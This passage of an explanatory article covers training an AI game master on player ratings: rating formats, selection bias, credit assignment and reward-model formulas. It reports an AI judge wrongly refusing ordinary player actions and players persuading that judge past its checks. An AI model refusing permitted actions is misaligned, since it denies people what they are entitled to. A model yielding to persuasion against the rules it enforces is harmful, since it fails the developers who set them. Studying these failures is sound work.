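# Training a Game's AI Decision-Maker on Player Ratings

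## What a language model decides in a game, and how feedback training works

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces words that plausibly follow it. Game developers use these models for work once done by a human referee or by rules that programmers wrote in advance. In tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, the referee is called the game master. Players say in ordinary speech what their characters attempt, and the game master describes the world, applies the rules and speaks for everyone the characters meet. *Large Language Models as RPG Game Masters* (Vanwichelen and Berlaimont, 2025) names AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure launched in 2019, as one of the first products to give that whole role to a model.

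Such a game can also let players rate the model's decisions, typically one at a time with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and its developer can use the ratings to retrain the model. Whether this makes the model a better game master depends on what it was deciding, because different kinds of decisions have different standards.

### Ruling, storytelling and playing

*Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses of these models by role. A model can play in place of a human, control a non-player character (one that no player controls), assist the player, act as game master, or run a single game mechanic. For ratings, it is enough to distinguish between ruling on what a player attempts, choosing what happens next, and playing a character or opponent.

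In a text adventure, a player standing at the edge of a chasm might type "I leap across". The model decides whether the leap succeeds, fails or depends on a dice roll. It then narrates the result, such as a landing on the far side or a fall to a ledge ten metres down. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons appear below the narration.

The rules give a right answer, or something close to one, on whether the leap needs a roll. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a horror role-playing game whose rulebook calls for a roll when the action is uncertain, failure would have a meaningful consequence and the action is not routine. Jumping a wide chasm meets all three conditions and jumping a crack in the pavement meets none, whatever the player hopes for and however eloquently they describe the jump. The paper leaves out social skills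 such as persuasion and intimidation because human game masters differ too much over how such attempts should turn out, so some rulings still have no agreed answer.

The rules don't determine what should happen after the landing. A rope bridge might collapse behind the character, or a stranger might be waiting with a lantern. Either is a good choice if the players enjoy it. *FIREBALL* (2023) reports that when people evaluated narration from models trained on its collection of recorded Dungeons & Dragons play, the most common theme in their comments was that they did not want the model to take control of their characters. A narrator who adds that the character drops to both knees and thanks the gods after landing has made a decision that belonged to the player, even though this breaks no rule.

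The standard changes again when the model plays a non-player character. These characters include allies and merchants as well as enemies, and Gallotta and colleagues write that "their goal is never to win". A bandit on the far side of the chasm should put up a fight that the player can lose, but the bandit should probably lose more often than not. A bandit who plays perfectly, or who surrenders as soon as the player asks, is a design fault.

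These standards can conflict in a single turn. A correct ruling may send the character into the chasm when a successful landing would have made a better story, but a chasm that nobody ever falls into presents no challenge. The player judges the turn on all of these standards with a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### From a thumb to a changed model

The model generates its ruling on the leap one token at a time rather than looking up a stored answer. A token is a word or piece of a word. As Vanwichelen and Berlaimont explain, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same leap typed twice can get two different rulings.

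The model can be treated as a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible decisions in each situation. Suppose that when a player tries to leap the chasm, the model calls for a roll 70% of the time, allows the leap outright 25% of the time and forbids it 5% of the time. Training the model on ratings changes these probabilities.

Fine-tuning is the usual way to change a model's tendencies. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of internal values that its makers set by training it on enormous quantities of text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing that training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, which affects everyone who plays the updated version. Rewriting the model's instructions doesn't change the weights. Neither does saving a note that one player dislikes spiders, which affects only that player.

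The simplest way to use ratings is to keep the decisions that earned a thumbs up and train the model to imitate them. A more involved method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes as using human feedback as the reward. The policy produces many decisions, each decision receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. People cannot score decisions as fast as training requires, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, on existing ratings to predict how a person would rate a new decision. The policy then trains on those predicted ratings, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

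A thumbs up for the leap across the chasm also affects decisions in other situations, such as picking a lock or lying to a guard. The reward model learns which features of a decision tend to go with approval, and the policy learns to produce those features in other situations too. If players mostly approved of the leaps that succeeded, the ratings fit "players like fair rulings" and "players like landing safely" about equally well. The training procedure can't distinguish between these explanations, because the reward model predicts approval regardless of the reason for it.

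### The player is not an annotator

Companies that build chatbots have commonly paid annotators to do this work. Annotators get written guidelines and outputs to score or compare, and they gain nothing if one output beats another. Chen and colleagues prepared their test under roughly similar conditions. Experienced Keepers (game masters in Call of Cthulhu) checked each sample against the true facts of the scene. A second Keeper independently reviewed every sample, and a third checked a random tenth.

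The player at the chasm rates rulings under none of these conditions. The player has a stake in the outcome, because a character built up over many hours may be about to die. Nobody has explained whether a thumbs down means "this breaks the rules", "this is badly written" or "I wanted to get across". The player also sees only part of the game state, the record of everything currently true in the game world. If the far edge is crumbling or an invisible archer is waiting behind a rock, a correct ruling can look arbitrary to a player who doesn't know that.

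Unlike an annotator, a player has played the forty turns that led to the chasm and knows whether the fall was exciting. This arguably makes players better judges of what should happen next. It helps them much less in judging the ruling, which depends on the rulebook and on facts they may not have.

### How well models run games in late 2026

How much ratings could improve a model depends on what it gets wrong without them. *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concluded that its models could not act as game master unaided. *Skill Check* (2023) gave ChatGPT fifteen basic game-mastering tests, and it passed four in English and six in Spanish. Newer models are much better at keeping a story consistent. *Co-Creativity at the Table* (2026) follows a Dungeons & Dragons podcast with ChatGPT as a participant, and finds that players complained about inconsistency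 in the first season but not in the later seasons it examined. However, a human game master still kept track of the game state and decided the consequences.

In the most careful measurement of rulings, Chen and colleagues gave 22 models 5,376 player statements, each with the facts of the scene, and asked whether the action needed a roll. The skills tested included jumping. On average, the models waived 9.26% of the rolls that the rules required and called for a needless roll in only 0.08% of routine cases, so almost all the errors favoured the player. The average error rate was 3.63% when the player stated the action plainly and 17.05% under the most persuasive style of phrasing. Newer models were not reliably stricter. The overall error rate ranged from 2.47% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 18.17% for GPT-5.4, which was released later.

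The average of one required roll in ten reflects the test material as much as the models. Three models wrote the scenarios and statements, and the error rate was 17.00% on Gemini's set but 2.11% on GPT's. Each item was also a single decision, without the accumulated history of a real session.

In a Belgian trial of whole sessions, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026, *CriticaLLM*) built an automated game master for short three-room adventures, with simplified rules inspired by Dungeons & Dragons. One model tells the story and runs the enemies. A separate judge model reads everything a player types before the storytelling model receives it, and either passes it on or rejects it with an explanation. Andariel (2026, *Une IA peut-elle vraiment devenir maître de jeu ?*) explains that the roles are split because a single chatbot would have to improvise with the players and resist them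 at the same time. Nine experienced volunteer role-players played the game and filled in a questionnaire.

| Statement | Players answering "yes" or "rather yes", out of 9 |
|---|---|
| The game respected the initial theme | 9 |
| The story was coherent | 8 |
| Enemies' choices were credible | 9 |
| The game understood what the player intended | 4 |
| The player's choices had an impact | 3 |
| There were interesting surprises or twists | 2 |
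| The player met strange behaviour | 8 |
| The judge rejected at least one action | 9 |
| The rejections were legitimate | 6 |
| The checks were easy to get around | 6 |

The story stayed within its frame, but the players had less freedom. Berlaimont and colleagues attribute this partly to limited memory, since the storyteller received only a plot summary and the last three phases of play, and partly to a real conflict between protecting a plot and letting players change it.

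The judge produced the oddest failures. It blocked a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical. It stopped a female character from exploring alone but allowed a male character to do so. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont, whose master's thesis led to the project, describe a Star Wars adventure in which the storyteller placed a hostile spaceship inside a dungeon. The judge then blocked every sword attack on the spaceship because a sword cannot damage one.

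The thesis and the later paper differ on whether the refusals were fair, though both use the same nine questionnaires. The thesis reports that refusals often felt unwarranted to people who were playing honestly, while the paper describes most of them as legitimate. Neither account is strong evidence, because both rely on the opinions of players whose own actions had been refused. The robustness results are also mixed. When the researchers tried eleven kinds of persuasion on the judge, it gave way in 8.0% of cases with the most resistant model and 21.9% with the least resistant, but six of the nine players thought the checks were easy to get around.

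The trial was also small. As Andariel points out, no group played under a human game master for comparison, and the four models (Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, Mistral Small and GPT-4o-mini) were well behind the best available in late 2026. Still, the trial's judge erred towards refusal, while the models in the Call of Cthulhu test erred towards leniency. The tasks differed, since the judge decided whether an action could happen at all and the Call of Cthulhu models decided whether it needed a roll. But a developer cannot assume which way a given model will err before any player has rated it, and players have far more reason to complain about a wrongful refusal than about a free success.

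Commercial developers divide the work in a similar way. *SpiralAI・佐々木雄一氏が語る「AIゲームマスター」の設計思想* (各務, 2026), an article on the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp, reports on a November 2026 talk by Yuichi Sasaki, founder of the Tokyo company SpiralAI. Sasaki assigned an AI game master four functions: remembering past events and promises, keeping characters consistent, judging what players attempt, and keeping places and times free of contradiction. The company combines several specialised agents instead of leaving everything to one model, and they must work quickly because five minutes is too long to wait for a reply in a conversation. The system already runs in RyzaChat, a role-playing game. According to GameBusiness.jp's *SpiralAI、「AIライザ」開発から生まれた「SpiralLLM」提供開始* (2026), the game opened in August 2026 and uses a dedicated AI to decide who wins a battle and who obtains an item, so players cannot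 settle these outcomes just by declaring them.

Sasaki illustrated the need for a judge with a player who announces that the enemy dragon has suddenly exploded. An ordinary chatbot may simply go along with it, which ruins the game. SpiralAI's judging AI can reject the proposal or accept it if it is persuasive enough, and the developer can set how generous the AI should be. The system may also ease the difficulty when a player seems about to stop having fun. Chen and colleagues would count a ruling changed by persuasion as an error, but SpiralAI's system lets developers allow it. "Correct under the rules" therefore means correct under the rules this particular game has adopted, and a studio can't check its players' ratings against those rules unless it writes them down.

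A language model seems to need less skill to be a believable opponent than to win. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, reports on a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played the card-battle game Slay the Spire at its highest difficulty. They struggled in the later stages and died because they played too cautiously. Yet all nine of the Belgian players found their enemies' choices credible, even though much weaker models made those choices.

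### What researchers have trained game models on

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language-model game master on live player ratings from end to end. The closest studies each include some parts of that process. CriticaLLM involved no fine-tuning, though Berlaimont and colleagues mention fine-tuning as one possible fix for a judge that takes ghosts too literally.

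*I Cast Detect Thoughts* (2022) trained a game master by reinforcement learning. The reward came from a second model that predicted what players would do next, and the game master scored well when the predicted action matched the one its guidance was meant to prompt. Its guidance was about three times as likely to achieve its aim as an ordinary text generator's, but that result gives little indication of whether players enjoyed the game. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020), the character models in a deployed fantasy game learned from what real players wrote, "not from rewards".

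Recent work on fine-tuning for games mostly uses training signals that don't come from players. *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (2026) fine-tuned a character model on a curated dataset. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) trained a small model on pairs of better and worse moves, and built some of those pairs from automatic checks of the game's rules. Imitating successful play raised the model's score on a suite of fourteen dialogue games from 13.05 to 43.85, and training on the pairs then raised it to 48.52. Automatic checks suit a word puzzle, where software can verify that a move is bad. They would help somewhat with the ruling on the chasm, but very little with deciding who is waiting on the other side.

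Researchers have used player ratings to steer stories before, in an older kind of program called a drama manager. They collected ratings of story episodes from earlier players, used them to predict which path through a branching story a new player would rate highest, and had the program nudge the player towards it. Human authors had written every branch in advance, and the researchers did not use the ratings to train a language model.

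## Collecting ratings: what players can signal and who responds

When a player falls into the chasm and presses thumbs-down, a developer has to work out which decision the rating was about, what the player could see at the time, and how the players who pressed nothing would have voted before training on it. The answers depend partly on the rating format and more on the data that the game stores with the rating.

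### What each format can tell a developer

| Signal | What it can reveal | Cost to play |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb on one decision | Approval or disapproval, without a reason | Almost none, since the player can ignore the buttons |
| Stars on one decision | Strength of approval, if players use the scale alike | Small, but the player has to think of a number |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two versions the player prefers | Large, since play stops while the player reads both |
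| End-of-session rating | Whether the session as a whole went well | None until the session is over |
| Implicit signal, such as a retry or a quit | What the player did next | None |

Thumbs ratings are quick to give, but few people give them. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 40,000 sessions from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant and found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. Most people don't bother because a rating does almost nothing for their own task. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1–3% of users, and earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make people less satisfied.

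Occasional requests can still bring in far more answers than a button alone. *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* (Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) describes a research edition of PowerWash Simulator, a commercial game about cleaning, that was made with the game's developer and questioned players as they played. A message warned that a question was coming. The player then lost control of the character until they answered or pressed "Skip". Questions came at most six times an hour and at least five minutes apart, and every twelve answers earned a cosmetic item. The prompts drew 177,802 answers about how players were feeling. Players could also report their mood from the game menu, at most once every half hour, and did so 24,107 times. However, all 11,080 participants had chosen to install a research version, and they were rating their mood rather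 than a decision that had just gone against them. Players interrupted in the middle of a jump may be less willing to answer.

Star ratings can record finer detail than thumbs, but one player's three stars may be another's four, and a single player's standard also shifts. A competent fight may get four stars after a dull hour and two after a thrilling one. *Your Gameplay Says It All* (2019), a study of motivation in the online shooter The Division, therefore treats experience as relative, citing anchoring, habituation and recency effects, and earlier research in which rankings proved more reliable than scores. People may also give the same score to things they would rank differently if asked. In a small check by Hong and colleagues, when responses were scored separately from 1 to 4, both responses in a pair got the same score 60% of the time.

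Side-by-side choices avoid the problem of the scale but need many more judgements. For *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), 600 people judged ten images by several methods. Rating each image took ten judgements, while comparing every image with every other took 45. In general, *n* items make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, though a developer could compare only a sample of them. In a game, if the screen offers both a safe landing and a fall, the player is choosing what happens to the character rather than judging a ruling. The format works better when both versions contain the same ruling and differ only in the narration, or when the choice is between the rope bridge and the stranger with the lantern. The game should also randomise which version appears on the left, because Chang and colleagues found that people read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one.

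An end-of-session rating doesn't interrupt play, but it is hard to connect to any particular decision. Anthropic uses one in Claude Code, its programming tool, which asks "How is Claude doing this session?" and stores only the number the user picks, with no transcript. That protects privacy, and the average rating can reveal a bad update, but it can't teach a model which of forty rulings in a session to change.

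### Behaviour as a signal

Most players will leave no rating, only a record of what they did. In the 40,000 sessions that yielded 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. They also found 756 cases of skimming, where the user sent the next message within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the response.

The same behaviour can mean different things in a game and in a conversation with an assistant. Repeating a question to an assistant often means that the first answer failed, but a player who types "I attack" five times may just be in a long fight. A player may reply quickly out of boredom or because they are absorbed in the action. One who retries the leap may think the ruling was wrong, or may accept it and want a better roll. Players may quit because they are frustrated or because it is time for dinner, and their return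 the next day may have more to do with their friends than with the game master.

Silence is harder still to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes a response but has no reason to copy it. A developer who treats copying as approval therefore has some positive examples but no definite negative ones. Some responses are also more likely than others to provoke a reaction, so the data will cover a fall into a chasm much better than a door that opens normally.

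Even so, behaviour carries some information that the text lacks. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and estimated gaze of crowd workers as they questioned chatbots and rated the answers. A model given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred only 55% of the time, and adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. The mouse data helped most with long answers, because people had to scroll through them. A text adventure could record scrolling without a camera, but 64% is too low to treat any single prediction as a player's rating. It would be safer to keep implicit signals in a separate column and check them against explicit ratings of the same decisions.

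### What to store with a rating

A thumbs-down by itself records only that somebody was unhappy. To make a training example of it, the developer needs the decision and everything that bore on it:

| Record | Example from the leap | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The player's words and the text already on screen | "I leap across", plus the preceding turns | Shows what the player knew |
| Full game state | The far edge is crumbling; an archer is hiding | Lets a reviewer recognise a correct ruling that looked arbitrary |
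| Applicable rule, with its version | Uncertain and dangerous actions need a roll | Gives the ruling a standard other than approval |
| Dice | Needed 12, rolled 4 | Separates bad luck from a bad ruling |
| Ruling and narration, stored separately | "Roll required"; the description of the fall | Allows the developer to retrain one without the other |
| Model, instructions and settings | The exact version in use that day | Keeps complaints about an old version away from a new one |
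| Rating, rater and timing | Thumbs-down after six seconds, unprompted | Allows corrections for who rates and when |

The game should store the same data for decisions that nobody rated. Without this data, a developer cannot calculate what share of rulings drew a reaction or make the corrections for missing ratings described below. The probability the model gave to the ruling it made is also worth keeping. If the model forbids a leap only 5% of the time, the log will contain few examples of that ruling, and an analyst may need to give them extra weight.

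Vuorre and colleagues stored play data from PowerWash Simulator in about this much detail. Whenever a player finished cleaning part of an object, the game recorded the time, the character's position, the equipment in use and the progress through the level. The researchers could compare each answer with what the player had been doing moments earlier. A game that uses a language model needs to store more detail, because its decisions are text and its rules may change between updates.

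### Finding the cause of a thumbs-down

Even a complete log doesn't show why a player complained. The player may be objecting to the ruling, the prose or the dice, and the real mistake may have come ten turns earlier, when the game master let a thief take the rope. Working out which of several earlier decisions deserves the credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

The simplest policy is to attribute a bad rating to the latest decision. That would penalize the ruling on the leap when the theft of the rope was at fault, and if this happened often, the model would learn to avoid calling for rolls at chasms. Reinforcement learning can spread a reward backwards over earlier decisions, but it needs many examples to identify the theft as the cause.

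A better-designed question removes some of the guesswork. The game can put one pair of buttons beside the ruling and another beside the narration, and follow an occasional thumbs-down with a short menu offering "wrong ruling", "badly written", "bad luck" and "something earlier". The Belgian trial's questionnaire asked separately about the judge's rejections and the game's grasp of what players intended. Players were happier with the rejections, so Berlaimont and colleagues could leave the judge's standards alone and look at the storyteller's instructions. A single overall score would have mixed the two complaints.

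Dice rolls offer another check on what players are rating, because the game will often make the same ruling in similar situations and then get different rolls. If players approve of "roll required" when the roll succeeds and reject it when the roll fails, their ratings mostly reflect the result of the roll.

### Cobot, an agent that players trained

The closest thing to a live trial of all this took place in 2000 in LambdaMOO, a text world of connected rooms where people typed what their characters said and did. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues) describes a software agent that spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held between five and twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room or introduce two users to each other. The other two actions started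 a "roll call", a local word game in which someone calls out a phrase and everyone who agrees joins in.

Any user could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. The program also counted friendly actions, such as a hug, as weak rewards and a spank as a weak punishment. It credited feedback to the most recent of the nine actions and passed some of it back to earlier ones. Cobot also answered people who spoke to it, and when some users rewarded or punished those replies, the program credited their feedback to an unrelated action.

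Cobot learned a separate value function for each user, meaning an estimate of how much reward each action would bring from that person in a given situation. It then combined the preferences of whoever was in the room. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, give three reasons for this design:

- Users had different tastes, so who was present mattered a great deal. A single function would have had to discover that for itself.
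- Cobot received fewer than 700 training examples a month. Tracking the presence of some 250 users in one function would have slowed its learning, and people stop giving feedback when they see no effect.
- The researchers expected a few users to do much more training than the rest and did not want those users to control Cobot's behaviour towards everyone.

Their third expectation proved correct. Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, about 5%. Of these users, 218 rated 20 or fewer actions and 15 rated 50 or more. One person, whom the researchers call User M, rated 594, nearly a fifth of all the rated actions.

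For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing and continued to choose among its actions nearly evenly. Its behaviour changed more for the users who trained it most. User M liked roll calls, and the policy learned from M's feedback chose them with a probability of 0.99. User S, who rated 69 actions, preferred comments on the state of the room, and the probability of choosing them rose from 0.11 to 0.38. Cobot's behaviour moved towards M's tastes when M arrived and back again when M left. Some preferences depended on the situation. User O, for example, disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several.

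The average reward fell over the five months, which would normally suggest failure. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could irritate them by October. And once Cobot behaved as its trainers wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. Users M and S gave less feedback as Cobot learned what they liked.

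The second explanation fits the data better than growing dissatisfaction does. If users had become unhappier, they should have given more punishments in place of rewards, but the combined total of rewards and punishments fell. Loss of interest in the commands would produce the same pattern, though, and the logs aren't enough to rule it out. In either case, a drop in thumbs-up per thousand rulings after an update doesn't necessarily mean that the rulings have become worse.

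Cobot's lessons also apply better to storytelling than to rulings, because none of its nine actions could be incorrect. A separate value function for each player makes sense for a taste such as liking mysterious strangers, but much less for the chasm, where two players at the same table should face the same rule however often one of them presses thumbs-down. With a single shared model, the developer would have to limit the influence of a player like User M in some other way, such as capping how many of one player's ratings count. Cobot's trainers could also see it change while they were still in the room, but a player who rates a language model may wait weeks for the next version, with little reason to keep rating in the meantime.

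### How missing ratings distort the result

Cobot's raters were a small and unusual part of its audience. The same is likely in a commercial game, and a simple calculation shows how far the result can mislead. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model makes 10,000 rulings, of which 80% are good. To keep things simple, suppose also that players are satisfied with every good ruling and dissatisfied with every bad one. Satisfied players rate 2% of the time and dissatisfied players 8% of the time:

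- 8,000 good rulings × 2% = 160 thumbs-up
- 2,000 bad rulings × 8% = 160 thumbs-down

The developer sees 160 of each and concludes that half the rulings are good. The error comes entirely from selection bias. Every player rated honestly and accurately, but dissatisfied players were four times as likely to respond.

If the developer knows the two response rates, the correction is easy. Dividing 160 thumbs-up by 0.02 gives 8,000 satisfied players, and dividing 160 thumbs-down by 0.08 gives 2,000 dissatisfied ones. The estimate returns to 80%. Without those rates, the same 320 ratings fit very different games:

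| Share of rulings that are good | Satisfied players who rate | Dissatisfied players who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 8% | 160 | 160 |
| 50% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 160 | 160 |
| 20% | 8% | 2% | 160 | 160 |

More ratings of the same kind would not help. Ten times as many rulings would produce 1,600 thumbs up and 1,600 thumbs down, and all three rows would still be equally plausible.

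The bias matters less when comparing two versions of a model, provided that players' rating habits stay the same. With the rates in the first row, an improvement from 80% to 90% good rulings would raise the apparent figure from 50% to about 69%, which exaggerates the change but gets its direction right. Even the direction becomes unreliable if the new version also changes who responds, for instance by refusing more actions and provoking players who had never rated before.

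### Correcting for unknown response rates

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) addresses the case in which nobody knows the response rates. It cites a deployed language model whose raw feedback suggested that 34% of its answers were good, while the corrected figure was 83%. The method is Bayesian, meaning it combines the data with explicit starting assumptions, called priors, and reports a range of plausible answers.

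The method first sorts interactions into topics by the similarity of their text. For each topic, it counts the total interactions, the rated interactions and the positive ratings. The expected counts depend on three unknowns: the share of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users. The data give only two equations, so the invented table has no single solution.

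Morandi and Viswanathan fill the gap with priors about how people use the buttons. They assume that roughly 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with a wide margin around both figures. They place no informative prior on quality itself. They weight each topic by its share of all interactions, so that topics that attract many complaints aren't overrepresented.

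Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several model answers each. They treated GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulated which answers would receive a thumb rating. In the main test, 62.5% of answers were good. The raw ratings gave an estimate of 26%, while the corrected estimate was 55%, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%. Versions of the method without informative priors on response rates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. In 50 repeats of the simulation, the range always contained the true value, but it was typically about 40 points wide.

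They also varied how often dissatisfied users responded, from as often as satisfied users to thirty times as often. The method's error stayed between 4 and 13 points, while the error of the raw ratings grew from 2.5 points to 43. When the two groups responded equally often, however, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points to 12.5.

A game developer should expect worse results than these. About 17% of interactions in the main test received feedback, far more than the rates reported for real assistants, and every simulated rating matched the true quality of the answer. The 7% prior also exactly matched the simulated average response rate of satisfied users. For a new product, the paper's suggested shortcut is to set the priors from dashboard counts by assuming that about half of all answers are good. In the invented game, this gives a response rate of 3.2% for both groups, which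 is the 50% row of the table. The shortcut's central values imply that 50% of answers are good whatever the counts are. The wide margins around those values allow other estimates, but the method then depends heavily on differences between topics and on luck.

For rulings, a developer can measure quality more directly by having an experienced game master grade 200 rulings drawn at random from the log, rated or not. If 160 were good, the estimated share of good rulings would be 80%, give or take about 5.5 points. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend a small graded set of this kind as a check on their own method. The developer can also use it to work out the response rates, by comparing the estimated numbers of good and bad rulings with the thumbs each kind received. Grading works less well for storytelling, where the game master's taste may not match the players'. For storytelling, the game could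 instead put its question to a random sample of players, though some will press "Skip".

### What players notice and model judges miss

If an expert can grade rulings, a second language model could presumably grade all of them, and the developer could do without player ratings. Unlike players, the model would never skip a rating and would have no character to lose. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) provides the best evidence against relying on such a judge, although it studied ordinary chatbots.

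In one experiment, a model damaged good answers to 500 difficult questions, many of them about programming or mathematics, in four ways, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Two other models then tried to repair each answer, both with and without a simulated user's explanation of the fault. The larger model succeeded in 95.6% of cases with the explanation and 86.3% without it, and the smaller model in 77.9% and 42.7%. Feedback from 1,000 real conversations raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

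The researchers then took the cases where only the version made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model to choose between the two versions. In the real conversations, it chose the repaired answer in only 34% of cases for the larger repair model and 54% for the smaller one. It could also declare a tie, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The judge tended to favor improvements in style, and in a further test, models judged less accurately on problems they could not have fixed unaided.

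This challenges an earlier, less hopeful study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which found that using the content of users' feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that results like these reflect what automatic judges fail to notice. Their case is strongest for the damaged answers, where they knew what was wrong. In the real conversations, they measured whether a revision addressed the user's complaint. That is easier for a model that has read the complaint, and the user may have been mistaken. Their automatic measure also agreed well with human checkers on the damaged answers but poorly on the real ones.

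Hong and colleagues reached a compatible result when they asked 26 models to predict how real users had reacted to an equal mix of liked and disliked responses. All 26 leaned towards predicting likes. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the liked responses but only 61.5% of the disliked ones. A smaller model trained on about 17,000 real reactions recognised 72.4% of the disliked responses, so the reactions contained information that the general-purpose models had not learned.

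A thumbs rating conveys less information than the written feedback in the repair experiment. When the simulated user said only that something was wrong, the repair rate rose by 3.4 percentage points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller one, roughly a third of the gain from a full explanation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not retrain any model on the feedback, though they expect the benefit to carry over. These results make an optional text box worth adding beside the thumbs in a game. A comment such as "I tied the rope to the tree two turns ago" identifies a mistake that would be hard to find in the log from a thumbs-down alone.

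Some comments will apply only to the person who wrote them. In the real conversations, an automatic filter judged that just under half of the feedback would apply to everyone asking the same question. A game developer would need a similar filter to separate faults that matter to any player, such as a forgotten rope, from personal preferences that belong in one player's settings, such as a request for fewer spiders.

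## Turning ratings into training

Training the policy on player ratings requires converting each thumbs-up or thumbs-down into a number that sets how far to raise or lower the probability of a decision. The training procedure can either fit a reward model to the ratings and train the policy on its predictions, or train the policy on the ratings directly. The same situation rarely comes up twice in a game, which largely determines the choice between these methods.

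### Predicting a thumb

Call the situation *x*. It includes the player's words, the game state and the earlier turns. Call the decision *y*, and let *s* be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The reward model takes in *x* and *y* and outputs a single number *u*, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. The logistic function, written σ, converts that number into a probability:

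p = σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. Training compares it with what the player actually pressed, using a penalty known as the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms counts for each rating. If the reward model predicts an 80% chance of approval and the player approves, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the player disapproves, it is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over all rated decisions, so confident mistakes have the largest effect. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small layer that outputs a score.

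This method needs only one rated decision per situation, which is all a thumbs button provides. Its weakness is that *x* may predict the rating better than *y* does. A player who has just won a fight may approve of whatever comes next, so the reward model can lower its loss by detecting the victory and ignoring the ruling.

### Comparing two decisions

When somebody sees two narrations of the same fall and picks one, the developer can use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each option a hidden score *r* and assumes that

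P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

A narration with a score of 1.2 should beat one with a score of 0.2 in 73% of comparisons. Training fits the scores by minimising −ln σ(r₁ − r₂) over all the recorded choices, where r₁ is the score of the option the person chose and r₂ is the score of the other.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 also give 73%, so the formula gives the same result for two good narrations as for two dreadful ones equally far apart, and scores from different scenes have no common scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem this caused in training Meta's role-play characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team looked for difficult conversations by picking those with low average scores, but got four times too many role-playing and romantic ones because longer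 conversations scored lower. They switched to picking conversations in which the scores of alternative replies varied widely.

Pairs do have an advantage. The situation is the same for both options, so it can't explain the choice. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta study, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a reward model loses without pairs. They took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one random answer from each pair and labelled it 1 or 0. A model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This is encouraging for a game, but the labels came from annotators who had compared both answers, and a player sees only one ruling.

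### Changing the policy and holding it back

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to decision *y* in situation *x*, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the starting model. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

average r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's decisions. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones:

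KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

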